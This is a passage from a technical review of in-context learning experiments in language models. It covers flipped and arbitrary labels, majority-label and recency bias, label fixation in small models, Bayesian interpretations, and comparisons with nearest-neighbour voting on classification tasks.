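The repeated query also never had a label at odds with the rest of the prompt. With ordinary labels, the repetition had the right label, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model copied it. With flipped labels, the repetition contradicted the model's prior knowledge but matched every other demonstration. The experiment therefore can't show how often a single mislabelled duplicate would mislead these models. The four repetitions also change the label counts. If the other demonstrations are evenly split, the repeated label becomes the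 most frequent, so majority label bias could have contributed to the perfect score.

The newer and larger Llama models may be less affected by wrong labels than GPT-J, but the studies also differ in scoring and dataset, so their results can't establish this. A fair comparison would put a wrongly labelled duplicate in the same prompts for both groups of models and use the same scoring.

### Flipped labels and model size

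In their flipped-label experiment, Wei and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations of each class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% means a model is following the flipped labels. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models did not fall below chance, and the smaller models in other families often stayed above it.

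Copying the last or the most frequent label can't explain a score of 22.5%. With balanced, randomly chosen demonstrations, those labels are unrelated to the query, so copying them would give about 50%. To score much lower, the model has to connect the query with demonstrations of the same class, whether by learning the flipped mapping or by copying the label of the demonstration closest in meaning.

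Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override their prior knowledge in this way. Kossen and colleagues disagree, because with enough demonstrations their smaller models also followed flipped labels more often than chance. Size still made a difference. On SST-2, flipping the labels lowered accuracy, measured against the labels in the prompt, by 34 points for Llama 2 7B but only 2 points for Llama 2 70B. On AG News, where each topic was given the next topic's name, even the 70B model's accuracy fell by 51 points.

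The models also predicted flipped labels with less confidence than ordinary ones, even when demonstrations filled the prompt. An instruction that "negative" meant "positive" helped when there were few demonstrations, but the benefit disappeared as their number grew.

The order of the demonstrations also mattered. When half had ordinary labels and half had flipped ones, the models tended to follow whichever mapping came later. This differs from recency bias, in which models favour one particular label rather than a way of labelling.

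More recent models show a similar mixture. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight demonstrations. On SST-2, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.9% with correct labels but 37.4% with eight flipped demonstrations, so it gave the flipped label more often than the true one. The instruction-tuned version scored 47.4% with flipped demonstrations, which is close to guessing.

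Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that models of this size cannot adopt flipped labels, because their "semantic override rate" was zero in every condition. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly. The accuracies are better evidence, and for the base Llama model they contradict the conclusion.

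On AG News with the topic names rotated, the instruction-tuned Llama model gave the true label 43.9% of the time and the label the prompt called for only 20.8%. About 35% of its answers matched neither. With four classes, chance is 25%, so the demonstrations disrupted the model's answers without teaching it the new names.

Model size also does not consistently predict the results at this scale. With eight flipped demonstrations, Google's Gemma 3 models scored 66.9% on SST-2 at 1 billion parameters, 81.6% at 4 billion and 63.0% at 12 billion, so the 4-billion model was the most resistant to the flipped labels.

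Two other studies suggest that models can learn flipped labels, but only with difficulty. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned rotated labels for financial sentiment, but needed many more demonstrations than it needed to take on a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared transformers with state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads to refer back to it, and with hybrids of the two. All of them learned flipped labels on some tasks, and the models with attention improved most as the number of demonstrations grew. None of these experiments used the leading models of 2026, so the figures may not apply to those models.

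### Arbitrary labels

Arbitrary labels, unlike flipped ones, don't conflict with a model's prior knowledge. When Wei and colleagues replaced the label words with "foo" and "bar", large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost much more. Models nearly always did better with these labels than with flipped ones. The model size needed to beat guessing depended on the task. Even small models did so on film-review sentiment. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters were near chance, and only the 540-billion version did clearly better.

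Kossen and colleagues also found that models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than flipped ones. Swapping which of "A" and "B" meant negative and which meant positive made little difference, so the models seem to have had no strong initial bias toward either assignment.

Yoo and colleagues found that models were more accurate with arbitrary labels consistently paired with the right inputs than with ordinary label words paired at random. The models therefore made some use of the pairing, which they would not have done if they had only recognized the task. Letters and numbers worked better than random words, perhaps because random words have unrelated meanings.

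Even experiments with entirely new tasks can't easily rule out copying from the most similar demonstration. Wei and colleagues gave models lists of 16 numbers labelled "foo" or "bar" according to a hidden linear rule. The largest Codex model, an OpenAI model for writing code, beat guessing by 19 points, while smaller ones beat it by no more than 9. The models couldn't have known the rule beforehand, but they might have beaten guessing by copying the label of the most similar list.

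The same doubt applies to a task that Kossen and colleagues built from private messages between two of the paper's authors. The model had to identify the writer of each message. Nearly all the models did better than chance, although the messages could not have been in their training data. The models may have learned how each author writes, or they may have found the most similar message in the prompt and copied its label.

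## Experiments that change the mix and order of labels

Researchers usually measure majority label bias and recency bias by keeping the labels correct and changing how many there are of each, or the order they come in, because random labels can hardly reveal either bias.

### The first measurements

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues were the first to measure both biases, using a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They gave it four labelled sentences from SST-2, varied the mix and order of the labels, and counted how often it answered "positive" on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. An accurate classifier would answer "positive" about half the time, regardless of the mix or order.

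When one label outnumbered the other in the prompt, GPT-3 usually favoured it heavily. When there were two of each, it leaned towards the label that came last, so two positives followed by two negatives led it to answer mostly "negative". Recency could also outweigh the majority, as when GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time after three positives followed by one negative. If 90 of every 100 answers on a balanced test set are "negative", at least 40 of them are wrong, so accuracy can't exceed 60%. This helps to explain why reordering the same four demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

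The same model also repeated answers when completing facts such as "Obama was born in". With four completed facts in the prompt, it repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, although one of those answers was correct only 24.7% of the time. The table breaks this down by position.

| Position of the repeated answer | How often GPT-3 gave it | How often it was right | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
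| First | 20.7% | 12.2% | 8.5 points |
| Second | 19.8% | 11.5% | 8.3 points |
| Third | 29.9% | 15.6% | 14.3 points |
| Fourth | 26.8% | 10.7% | 16.1 points |

GPT-3 repeated the third example's answer most often, but that answer was also correct most often. The last example had the strongest influence, which shows only when we subtract how often each answer was correct from how often GPT-3 repeated it.

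A single demonstration could also lower accuracy. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that such drops came from GPT-3 repeating that demonstration's label, which they count as majority label bias. But the only label in a prompt is also the most recent, and it belongs to the most similar demonstration, so a one-demonstration prompt can't separate the effects of frequency, recency and similarity.

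GPT-3's answers still depended on the queries. With one sentiment prompt, it labeled many negative sentences positive, but it gave "positive" an even higher probability when the sentence really was positive. Requiring a probability of 68% for "positive" instead of 50% raised accuracy to 94%. In log-odds, that threshold is log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75 nats. The prompt and the model's own word preferences had shifted every query towards "positive" by roughly that amount. Calibration relies on being able to remove such a shift.

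### Balanced labels in different orders

A model can give the same answer to every query even when the prompt contains equal numbers of each label. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models with eight or nine billion parameters. Two were ordinary language models and three were diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Guo and Yuan arranged balanced demonstrations in four orders and tried 20 pairs of label words, with 200 queries in each condition.

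With eight demonstrations that alternated between "positive" and "negative", four of the five models answered "positive" to 88–91% of the queries. Each label appeared four times and "negative" came last, so neither majority label bias nor recency bias explains this. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" almost every time. "Strong" and "weak" was the only pair that worked for all five models.

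Much of this came from the label words. Guo and Yuan found 45 combinations of model and word pair in which one label dominated the model's answers. In 33 of them, the model already favoured that label without demonstrations. An experimenter who used only one pair of words could easily mistake such a preference for copying.

The demonstrations sometimes mattered more. One of the diffusion models, iLLaDA, favoured "safe" over "unsafe" in a zero-shot prompt. With four or more balanced demonstrations, it never answered "safe" in any of the orders tested. With "ancient" and "modern", the label that the models mostly gave depended on the order. Three models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time when the labels alternated, and all five answered mostly "modern" when Guo and Yuan grouped the same demonstrations by label.

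Alternating the labels has an effect separate from the biases toward the most frequent label and the last one. With "true" and "false" alternating, Llama 3 answered "true" to 79–91% of queries when there was an even number of demonstrations (ten or more), but to only 28–44% when the number was odd. An odd number gives the prompt one extra "true" and puts it last, so both biases predict more "true" answers, not fewer. The model may simply be continuing the series, which would give "true" after "true, false, true, false" and "false" after "true, false, true".

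Liu found a similar effect in Pythia, a family of open research models. When the labels "cat" and "dog" alternated, models with at least a billion parameters scored 72 to 81 points lower than when the labels were shuffled. The last example was labeled "dog", so continuing the pattern would give "cat", but the queries described dogs. Alternating the labels is an obvious way to balance a prompt, but it seems to let the model continue the pattern instead of classifying the query.

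### Eight demonstrations with the same label

Liu tested an extreme case of majority label bias, in which all eight demonstrations are labeled "cat" and the input to classify is a dog. On four tasks set up this way, six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters had accuracy of 12% or lower, compared with 51–86% when the labels in the prompt were balanced, an effect Liu calls fixation.

When every demonstration had the same label and the question called for the other one, Pythia 1B scored 0% with eight demonstrations and with sixteen. Balanced prompts with sixteen demonstrations gave 65%. Five ways of separating the inputs from their labels made no difference in three sizes of Pythia. The failure was the same when every demonstration was labelled "dog" and the question was about a cat as when the two were swapped.

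Liu also varied how many of the eight labels matched. Pythia 1B's accuracy fell fairly smoothly as more labels matched. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, the largest of the six models, was still 42% with seven matching labels but dropped to 0% with eight.

One demonstration with the other label undid the effect when it came just before the query, raising accuracy from 0% to 100%, but made no difference at the start of the prompt.

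The 100% score probably came from copying rather than a return to classifying. In the cat-and-dog test, the prompts pushed the model towards "cat" and the queries were all dogs, so a model that repeated the last label, "dog", would get every one right. The score is also higher than any of the control accuracies, which makes copying more likely. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to include cats among the queries and check whether the model called them dogs too.

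Liu also tried calibration on Pythia 1B. It raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task and to 60% on the animal task, but left it at 0% on a negation task. On arithmetic, fixation looks like the shift that Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found in GPT-3, where the query still affected the probabilities despite the shift. Liu counts the remaining 40 points on the animal task as fixation that label bias can't explain.

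### Labels that never appear in the prompt

Liu replaced the labels with nonsense words to test whether fixation needs a single label that the model can repeat. When all eight labels were the same nonsense word, the models gave that word a probability above 92%. When the labels varied among "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the five words together received 42–67%, or about 8–13% each on average. The probability of "dog" stayed below 0.2% for a dog query. Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in the prompt as the only permitted answers.

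One test used four classes (dog, cat, bird and fish), three models and 20 queries, and was repeated with ten random seeds. The table gives the probability of "dog" over the model's whole vocabulary when "dog" was the right answer.

| Labels in the prompt | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| All four, balanced | 32.7% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
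| Five of eight are "dog" | 52.3% | 59.6% | 88.1% |
| Only "cat", "bird" and "fish" | 3.5% | 34.5% | 40.9% |
| All "cat" | 4.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

All three models had 0% accuracy when every label was "cat", and 78–92% when the labels were balanced. This confirms that fixation also occurs in tasks with more than two possible answers.

The results give less support to the idea that models choose only from the labels in the examples. When "dog" was missing but the other three animals were there, Llama and Qwen still gave "dog" a probability of 34.5% and 40.9%, and they answered correctly 44% and 46% of the time. Leaving a label out clearly made it less likely, but only Pythia, with 1% accuracy, came close to ruling it out.

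Ordinary animal labels raise the probability of "dog", and the top row suggests that nonsense labels may simply fail to do so, rather than suppress it. The probability was below 0.2% with nonsense labels, but it was no higher than that with no demonstrations. Without examples, little in the prompt indicates that a one-word animal name comes next, so most of the probability goes to other text. Zero-shot accuracy was still 80–95% because accuracy compares only the candidate labels with each other.

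Tests with two-word labels showed that the models picked up both the form of an answer and its content from the demonstrations. When the labels were "very positive" or "very negative", the probability that the answer would begin with "very" rose from under 0.1% to 74–98%, whichever label the prompt favoured. When the labels were just "positive", the models almost never began with "very". The word after "very" also followed the demonstrations. The probability that it would be "positive" was 80–86% when every label was "very positive" and 5–17% when every label was "very negative".

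### Inside a fixated model

Liu used the logit lens to follow the answer through the layers of Pythia 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the middle layers favoured the correct answer, "dog", and later layers replaced it with the label from the prompt. The change was gradual in Pythia and took only four or five layers in Llama.

Liu then used activation patching to test which layers were responsible, copying the attention heads' output at the last position from a run with balanced labels into the run with eight identical labels. In Pythia, patching three layers closed 98.4% of the gap in the probability of the right answer (95% confidence interval 84% to 112%), the second-best result among the 560 possible sets of three layers. In Llama, it took five layers to close 89% of the gap, and the best three closed only 42%.

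Four of Pythia's 128 attention heads were enough to recover 87.6%, but switching them off did not reduce fixation, presumably because other heads have the same effect.

The two fixated models that Liu examined had therefore extracted the relevant information from the query, but it did not reach the answer. Patching can't show why later layers override this information, because a model that copies a label and a model that has inferred that the label is always "cat" could both produce this result.

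### Could "always cat" be a reasonable conclusion?

Liu argues that fixation contradicts the Bayesian account of in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) sets out that account, in which a model uses the prompt as evidence about which task produced it. The model starts with a probability for each possible task, raises the probability of tasks that fit the demonstrations, and answers accordingly. The paper proves that such a learner's predictions become optimal as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, provided that the right task is distinct enough from the alternatives.

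Whether eight demonstrations labeled "cat" can distinguish the task "name the animal" from "always answer cat" depends on which animals they show. If all eight show cats, they can't, because both tasks predict every label perfectly. A Bayesian learner that gave "always answer cat" a 1% chance beforehand would still give it 1%, and should answer "dog" when shown a dog. Continuing to answer "cat" would then count heavily against the Bayesian account, unless the model assigned "always answer cat" a higher probability than "name the animal" from the start.

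The conclusion reverses if some of the eight examples are dogs labelled "cat". Suppose that under the rule "name the animal" a label is wrong 5% of the time. Four mislabelled dogs are then 160,000 times more probable under "always cat" than under "name the animal". This raises a 1% belief in "always cat" above 99.9%, so a Bayesian learner should now answer "cat".

Liu found that models given random labels still reached 45–73% accuracy in the four-class test, and concluded from this that mislabelling did not cause fixation. But eight identical labels, unlike random ones, support a single alternative task.

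A model might also pay attention to the labels and largely set the inputs aside. Under "name the animal", each label is then like a coin toss between "cat" and "dog", and after eight "cat" labels the belief in "always cat" is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5⁸) ≈ 0.72

The belief in "always cat" would be 14% after four matching labels and 99.8% after sixteen. A single "dog" label rules out "always cat" and returns the belief to zero. Going from seven matching labels out of eight to all eight therefore raises it from 0% to 72%, so this kind of inference can produce an abrupt change like the one in Qwen3-8B.

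Others have made the general point. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) uses a toy model to show that Bayesian selection among separate hypotheses leads to sudden changes in prediction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* predicts an S-shaped curve as demonstrations accumulate, and *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of demonstrations N* at which a model tips towards a hypothesis:

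N* = (−b / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Here b is the starting log-odds, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α sets how quickly additional evidence comes to add less. A starting belief of 1% makes b about −4.6. If α is zero and each "cat" label doubles the odds, γ is 0.69 and the tipping point is 6.6, so the seventh label would raise the belief above 50%. With the same γ and α at 0.3, it would take about 15 labels.

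The two-task version doesn't explain the result with seven "cat" labels and one "dog". The "dog" label rules out "always cat", so the learner should do as well as with balanced labels, but Qwen3-8B scored only 42%. The learner would have to consider another possibility, such as "usually cat".

The varied nonsense labels are weaker evidence against Bayesian inference than Liu suggests. Liu argues that labels such as "foo" and "bar" fit no coherent task, so ordinary answers such as "dog" should return. But the examples in a prompt can also show which words are allowed. In explaining the Bayesian account, the Stanford AI Lab counts the inputs, the labels, the format and the pairing of inputs with labels as evidence. The rule "answer with one of these five words" gives each observed label a probability of one in five, while "name the animal" gives "foo" almost none. Even if the second rule gave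 each nonsense label a probability of one in a thousand, eight such labels would favour the first rule by more than 10¹⁸ to 1, and a Bayesian learner would no longer expect "dog" either.

This reading also explains the four-class results better than a fixed list does. The labels "cat", "bird" and "fish" suggest that the answer is an animal, so "dog" is still a possible answer, and Llama and Qwen often gave it. Five nonsense words don't suggest a category that an unlisted answer could belong to.

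Liu argues from the logit lens that no Bayesian learner would work out the right answer and then discard it. This seems too strong, since Bayes' rule specifies what the final probabilities should be but not the order in which a network computes them. A model could first work out the answer under the task "name the animal" and only later weigh that task against "always cat".

The effect of order is much harder to reconcile with Bayesian inference. If the demonstrations are independent examples of one task, their order carries no information, but moving one of them from first to last place raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes related work showing that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter. Under this property, a learner's prediction stays the same on average when it is shown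 further examples drawn from its own predictions.

A more complex Bayesian learner could allow for the task changing partway through the prompt, which would justify giving later demonstrations more weight. Its answers would be much the same as those of a model with recency bias, so these experiments could not distinguish the two.

The calibration results also count against the simple version. A learner that gives the rule "always cat" a 72% probability would give "dog" 28% when the query is a dog, and 14% when the query is "N/A" and it has to guess. The real query doubles the probability of "dog", so calibration would correct the answer. This holds for any probability of "always cat" below 100%. The arithmetic result fits this prediction, but the negation result doesn't, because calibration recovered nothing there.

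The fixation study shows that identical labels can override a small model's ability to classify, and that the last label has extra influence. It does not refute Bayesian accounts in general. The most useful follow-up to test those accounts would compare eight cats labelled "cat" with eight mixed animals labelled "cat", since a Bayesian learner that uses the inputs should respond very differently to the two prompts.

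### Chat models and larger models

Liu's main results come from base models with at most eight billion parameters, and only one model is of the largest size. Instruction-tuned models also fixated when Liu gave them plain text, with gaps of 52 to 87 points between balanced and identical labels. In the chat format that such models normally receive, the gap shrank to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better by one measure with identical labels than with balanced ones. Two models are too few to establish the general effect of chat formatting, but the near-total failure of the base models is clearly a poor predictor of how an assistant behaves in ordinary use.

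Model size and reasoning may also matter. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost absent in models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode. That work concerns the position of information in general, so it only suggests that recency bias in demonstration labels would fade in the same way.

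### Images and the last label

In August 2026, Rostami reported a similar failure in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The demonstrations were labeled images, and most of the tests had four classes, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Rostami compared labels that were the correct class names, the same names shuffled among the images, or arbitrary words.

With correct names, eight of eleven open models became less accurate on photographs as demonstrations were added. Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 94% with no demonstrations to 43% with one and 38% with 64, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed at 96%. Qwen2-VL-2B always answered with a valid label, so formatting errors did not cause its drop in accuracy.

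Rostami blames copying of the most recent label. Qwen2-VL-2B's answer matched the last label on 83% of queries with one demonstration and on about 35–42% with more. After correcting for coincidental matches, the model copied on about 77% of queries with one demonstration and on 13–23% with more.

Copying can explain almost the whole drop in accuracy from the first demonstration. If the model copied on 77% of queries and was right on a quarter of those, and kept its zero-shot accuracy of 94% on the rest, it would score 41%, close to the 43% that Rostami measured. With more demonstrations, the same calculation gives an expected accuracy of 78–85%, but the model scored only 44–61%, so most of that loss must have another cause. The model might be copying labels from earlier demonstrations, which the copy rate doesn't count, or the extra images might disrupt it in some other way.

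Shuffling the names made little difference to Qwen2-VL-2B. The model may have ignored the demonstrations or copied the last label, and only the copy rate suggests copying. Arbitrary labels showed learning more clearly. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose only from 28% to 35%, while the larger Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 32% to 80%.

Rostami also trained small add-on modules in different parts of Qwen2-VL-2B without changing its original weights. On a task with simple shapes and arbitrary labels, modules in the early layers raised accuracy with 16 demonstrations from 39% to 96%, while modules of similar size in the late layers lowered it to 8%. This suggests the weakness is in how the model combines the demonstrations, well before it chooses an output word.

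Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned arbitrary labels, but its accuracy still dropped when the demonstrations used correct class names. On photographs, it fell from 88% to 12% with four demonstrations before partly recovering. Three other commercial models held steady. Copying a last label unrelated to the query would give about 25% accuracy, so it doesn't by itself explain a score of 12%. But Rostami ran that test only once, on 24 to 40 images, which gives a standard error of 7 to 9 points around 25%.

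## Comparisons with nearest-neighbour classification

Copying the label of a demonstration that resembles the query is often a good strategy, but copying the last label usually isn't, because that label often has nothing to do with the query. If a customer writes to a bank that "the machine swallowed my card", the label of the most similar earlier message is probably right, and a model that copies it will look like a good classifier. A nearest-neighbour classifier given the same demonstrations shows how much of the model's score could come from copying labels this way.

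### How software retrieves demonstrations

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, set out a method that many later studies follow. An encoder, which is a smaller language model that turns a text into a vector, processes every labelled example in advance. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector e(x) as well, and the software ranks the examples by a measure such as cosine similarity:

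similarity(x, xᵢ) = e(x) · e(xᵢ) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(xᵢ)‖)

The k examples with the highest values go into the prompt along with their labels, which play no part in the ranking.

Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, studied tasks with up to 150 labels, too many for a prompt of that time to show examples of each. They therefore retrieved 20 demonstrations per query from a pool with ten examples of each label. As a baseline, they gave each query the label of the most similar example.

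| Method | BANKING77 (77 labels) | HWU64 (64 labels) | CLINC150 (150 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the nearest example | 85.4% | 75.5% | 84.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 91.7% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 90.6% | 89.8% | 97.1% |

Guessing would score less than 2%, so copying the nearest label gets most of the way on all three. These tasks ask what a user wants, and people who want the same thing tend to use similar words. Emotions are different. On GoEmotions, a set of online comments, the nearest label scored only 11 out of 100 on F1, against 38 for LLaMA 2 70B. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's answers for a category that are right with the share of that category's texts that it finds.)

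The order of retrieved demonstrations matters too. Milios and colleagues put the most similar one last, just before the query. Reversing the order lowered the accuracy of OPT 13B, an older open model, from 85.7% to 73.6% on the banking task. Recency bias probably helps when the most similar demonstration comes last, because its label is also the best single guess.

Retrieval makes less difference when there are few labels. In *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3 8B averaged 73.3% on five such tasks with one random example per label, and 74.8% with examples picked by a word-matching retriever. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports that retrieval's advantage also shrinks as the prompt gets longer. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that choosing examples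 by similarity ignores what the model has already learned, so a similar example may add nothing.

### Eight neighbours, unanimous and divided

Suppose a news site sorts articles into sport and business, and the query is "Late goal sends United into the cup final". The eight nearest examples are all match reports labelled "sport", so the vote is 8–0. A model will answer "sport" whether it reads the query or copies any of the labels.

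Nearest-neighbour classification mislabels "United sells shares to pay for new stadium" as sport, although the article belongs under business. Four neighbours are about United's matches, with similarities of 0.81, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.60. The other four are about companies selling shares, with similarities of 0.72, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.63. The vote is tied 4–4. Breaking the tie by total similarity gives "sport" by 2.77 to 2.70, and the nearest neighbour is also labelled "sport". A language model can still classify the article correctly by using the meaning of "sells shares".

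A simple calculation shows how quickly a vote becomes reliable. Suppose the two classes are equally common and each neighbour independently shares the query's class with probability p. Then

odds that the majority label is right = (p / (1 − p))^(winning votes − losing votes)

With p at 0.7, the odds that an 8–0 vote is right are 879 to 1. A 5–3 vote is right 84% of the time, and a 4–4 vote gives no guidance. These figures assume that the neighbours are independent. Real neighbours resemble each other as well as the query and may share the same misleading feature, so their unanimous votes are wrong more often than 1 time in 880.

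### Voting on political texts

Mishra and colleagues made the most thorough comparison so far. They tested two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, on three datasets: Manifesto, which has 49 policy categories; CCC (US news reports of protests), which has five labels in the data; and BFRS (reports of political violence in Pakistan), which has 12. In one condition, they retrieved the 8 nearest examples from the whole training pool for Manifesto, 10 for CCC and 20 for BFRS. In another, they retrieved the two nearest examples from each category, for totals of 98, 10 and 24. All the model prompts in the table also included definitions of the categories. The scores are F1 on the test sets, with each category weighted by its frequency.

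| Method | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among the nearest examples | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |
| Mistral, no demonstrations | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Mistral, nearest | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Mistral, two per category | 0.513 | 0.668 | 0.719 |
| Mistral, random | 0.396 | 0.615 | 0.635 |
| Llama, no demonstrations | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Llama, nearest | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |
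| Llama, two per category | 0.527 | 0.644 | 0.767 |
| Llama, random | 0.490 | 0.610 | 0.732 |

On BFRS, the 20 nearest reports raised Mistral's score from 0.548 to 0.774. Voting among the same 20 labels scored 0.760. The share of the gain that voting recovers is therefore

(0.760 − 0.548) / (0.774 − 0.548) = 0.212 / 0.226 ≈ 94%

or 93% from the unrounded scores. Across the development and test sets, the share was 88–93% on BFRS and 74–75% on Manifesto. Mishra and colleagues left out CCC because its gain was too small to give a stable ratio.

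The 74–93% range is for Mistral only. The same calculation for Llama gives about 55% on BFRS and 35–49% on Manifesto. The vote is the same for both models, but Llama does better without demonstrations, so voting recovers less of its gain from them. The percentage depends heavily on how well the model does without demonstrations, so 74–93% shouldn't be taken as a general estimate of how much of in-context learning is voting. Still, a vote beat the 70-billion-parameter model on two of the three datasets when the model was given only the definitions.

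Random demonstrations gave a lower F1 than the nearest demonstrations in all 12 comparisons (two models, three datasets, development and test sets). Compared with no demonstrations, random ones raised Mistral's F1 on BFRS from 0.548 to 0.635, but they lowered both models' scores on CCC.

Retrieving equal numbers of examples from each category guarantees that the right label is in the prompt, but it scored lower than retrieving by similarity alone on Manifesto and BFRS, even when Mishra and colleagues matched the number of demonstrations. One likely reason is that equal numbers remove the majority label as a clue. With retrieval by similarity alone, the most frequent label made up 76% of the retrieved labels on BFRS and 53% on Manifesto, so majority label bias favours the right answer more often than not. But retrieving by category also brings in less similar texts, so the experiment can't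 separate the two effects.

Part of the benefit also came from examples that matched the query's source rather than its subject. All eight neighbours in the Plaid Cymru prompt name Plaid Cymru. When the retriever could not use sentences from the query's own manifesto, Mistral's test score fell from 0.551 to 0.483, losing nearly half of its gain from retrieval. The smaller gain is the one to expect for documents from a party that isn't in the training pool.

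### Where the model improves on the vote

With the nearest demonstrations and the definitions, the models beat the vote in five of the six model-dataset combinations, by 0.015 to 0.056 on the test sets. The exception was Llama on CCC. The definitions seem to have caused this, because Llama scored 0.685 with the demonstrations alone.

Mishra and colleagues then split the development queries by how much the neighbours agreed. The table gives the accuracy of the vote and of each model. "Closest contest" means the quarter of queries where the two leading labels were closest in total similarity.

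| Dataset | Neighbours | Vote | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto | Unanimous | 93.8% | 83.1% | 89.2% |
| Manifesto | Four or more labels | 41.9% | 48.5% | 50.7% |
| Manifesto | Closest contest | 28.9% | 47.6% | 49.2% |
| CCC | Unanimous | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| CCC | Four or more labels | 61.0% | 71.2% | 69.5% |
| CCC | Closest contest | 52.4% | 66.7% | 59.5% |
| BFRS | Unanimous | 97.7% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
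| BFRS | Four or more labels | 61.9% | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| BFRS | Closest contest | 49.3% | 58.4% | 63.4% |

The model improves on nearest-neighbour classification when the neighbours disagree, but not when they are unanimous. On Manifesto, it does worse than nearest-neighbour classification in the unanimous cases. Mistral must have departed from eight identical labels on at least 11% of those queries, and it was usually wrong when it did. Some of these departures may be answers that the researchers' software couldn't read, which made up 3.8% of Mistral's output in that condition. Even so, Mistral behaved quite differently from the small base models in Liu's fixation tests, which nearly always repeated a label when all eight demonstrations had it.

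Neighbours can also agree on the wrong label, as they did on a fifth of the unanimous CCC queries. Inconsistent labelling may be one cause, since the CCC training data contained forty identical texts with conflicting labels. Copying can also fail on rare categories. For one such CCC category, the right label appeared among the neighbours for only 12% of the documents, so no vote could have got the rest right.

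The pattern is similar for tabular data, but the model plays a smaller role. In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang and colleagues gave four models eight neighbours from each of 19 datasets, such as medical or credit records written out as a list of features. A vote weighted towards closer neighbours averaged 85.50%, and the best model, Gemma3-27B, 85.26%. When the labels split 4–4, three of the four models beat the vote by up to 3.6 points. When five, six or seven of the eight labels agreed, the vote beat all four models, and Qwen3-8B trailed it by 9.9 points when the split was 5–3.

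The distance to the neighbours also mattered. When labels were evenly split and the neighbours were unusually distant, all four models scored below the vote, by 1.6 to 9.8 points. A model can therefore improve on the vote when labels are split, but it won't necessarily do so. Models probably do better against the vote on political texts because they can already interpret the sentences, whereas a row of measurements means little without the labelled examples.

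Balancing the labels also reduced accuracy here. When Wang and colleagues picked eight examples from the nearest 32, with labels as evenly mixed as possible, accuracy fell on every dataset, by an average of 7.5 points for Gemma3-12B and 10.6 for Qwen3-8B. Balancing makes sense for randomly chosen demonstrations, where a majority label arises by chance, but when the demonstrations are neighbours it discards the information in their label counts.

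### Changing the neighbours' labels

Changing the neighbours' labels can show whether a model uses them, which comparing scores can't do. Mishra and colleagues exchanged one pair of labels per dataset: welfare and environmentalism on Manifesto, protest and rally on CCC, and assassination and terrorism on BFRS. A nearest-neighbour vote would have a switch rate of 100%, because exchanging the labels also exchanges their vote counts and total similarities. The models' switch rates on the test sets were lower.

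| Prompt | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, demonstrations only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral, with definitions | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama, demonstrations only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama, with definitions | 9% | 20% | 79% |

When the prompt contained only demonstrations, Llama followed the exchanged labels more often than Mistral did. When the prompt also included the original definitions, Llama mostly ignored the exchanged labels on Manifesto and CCC but still followed them on BFRS. BFRS had the most demonstrations per prompt and the most uniform neighbourhoods, either of which might explain the difference.

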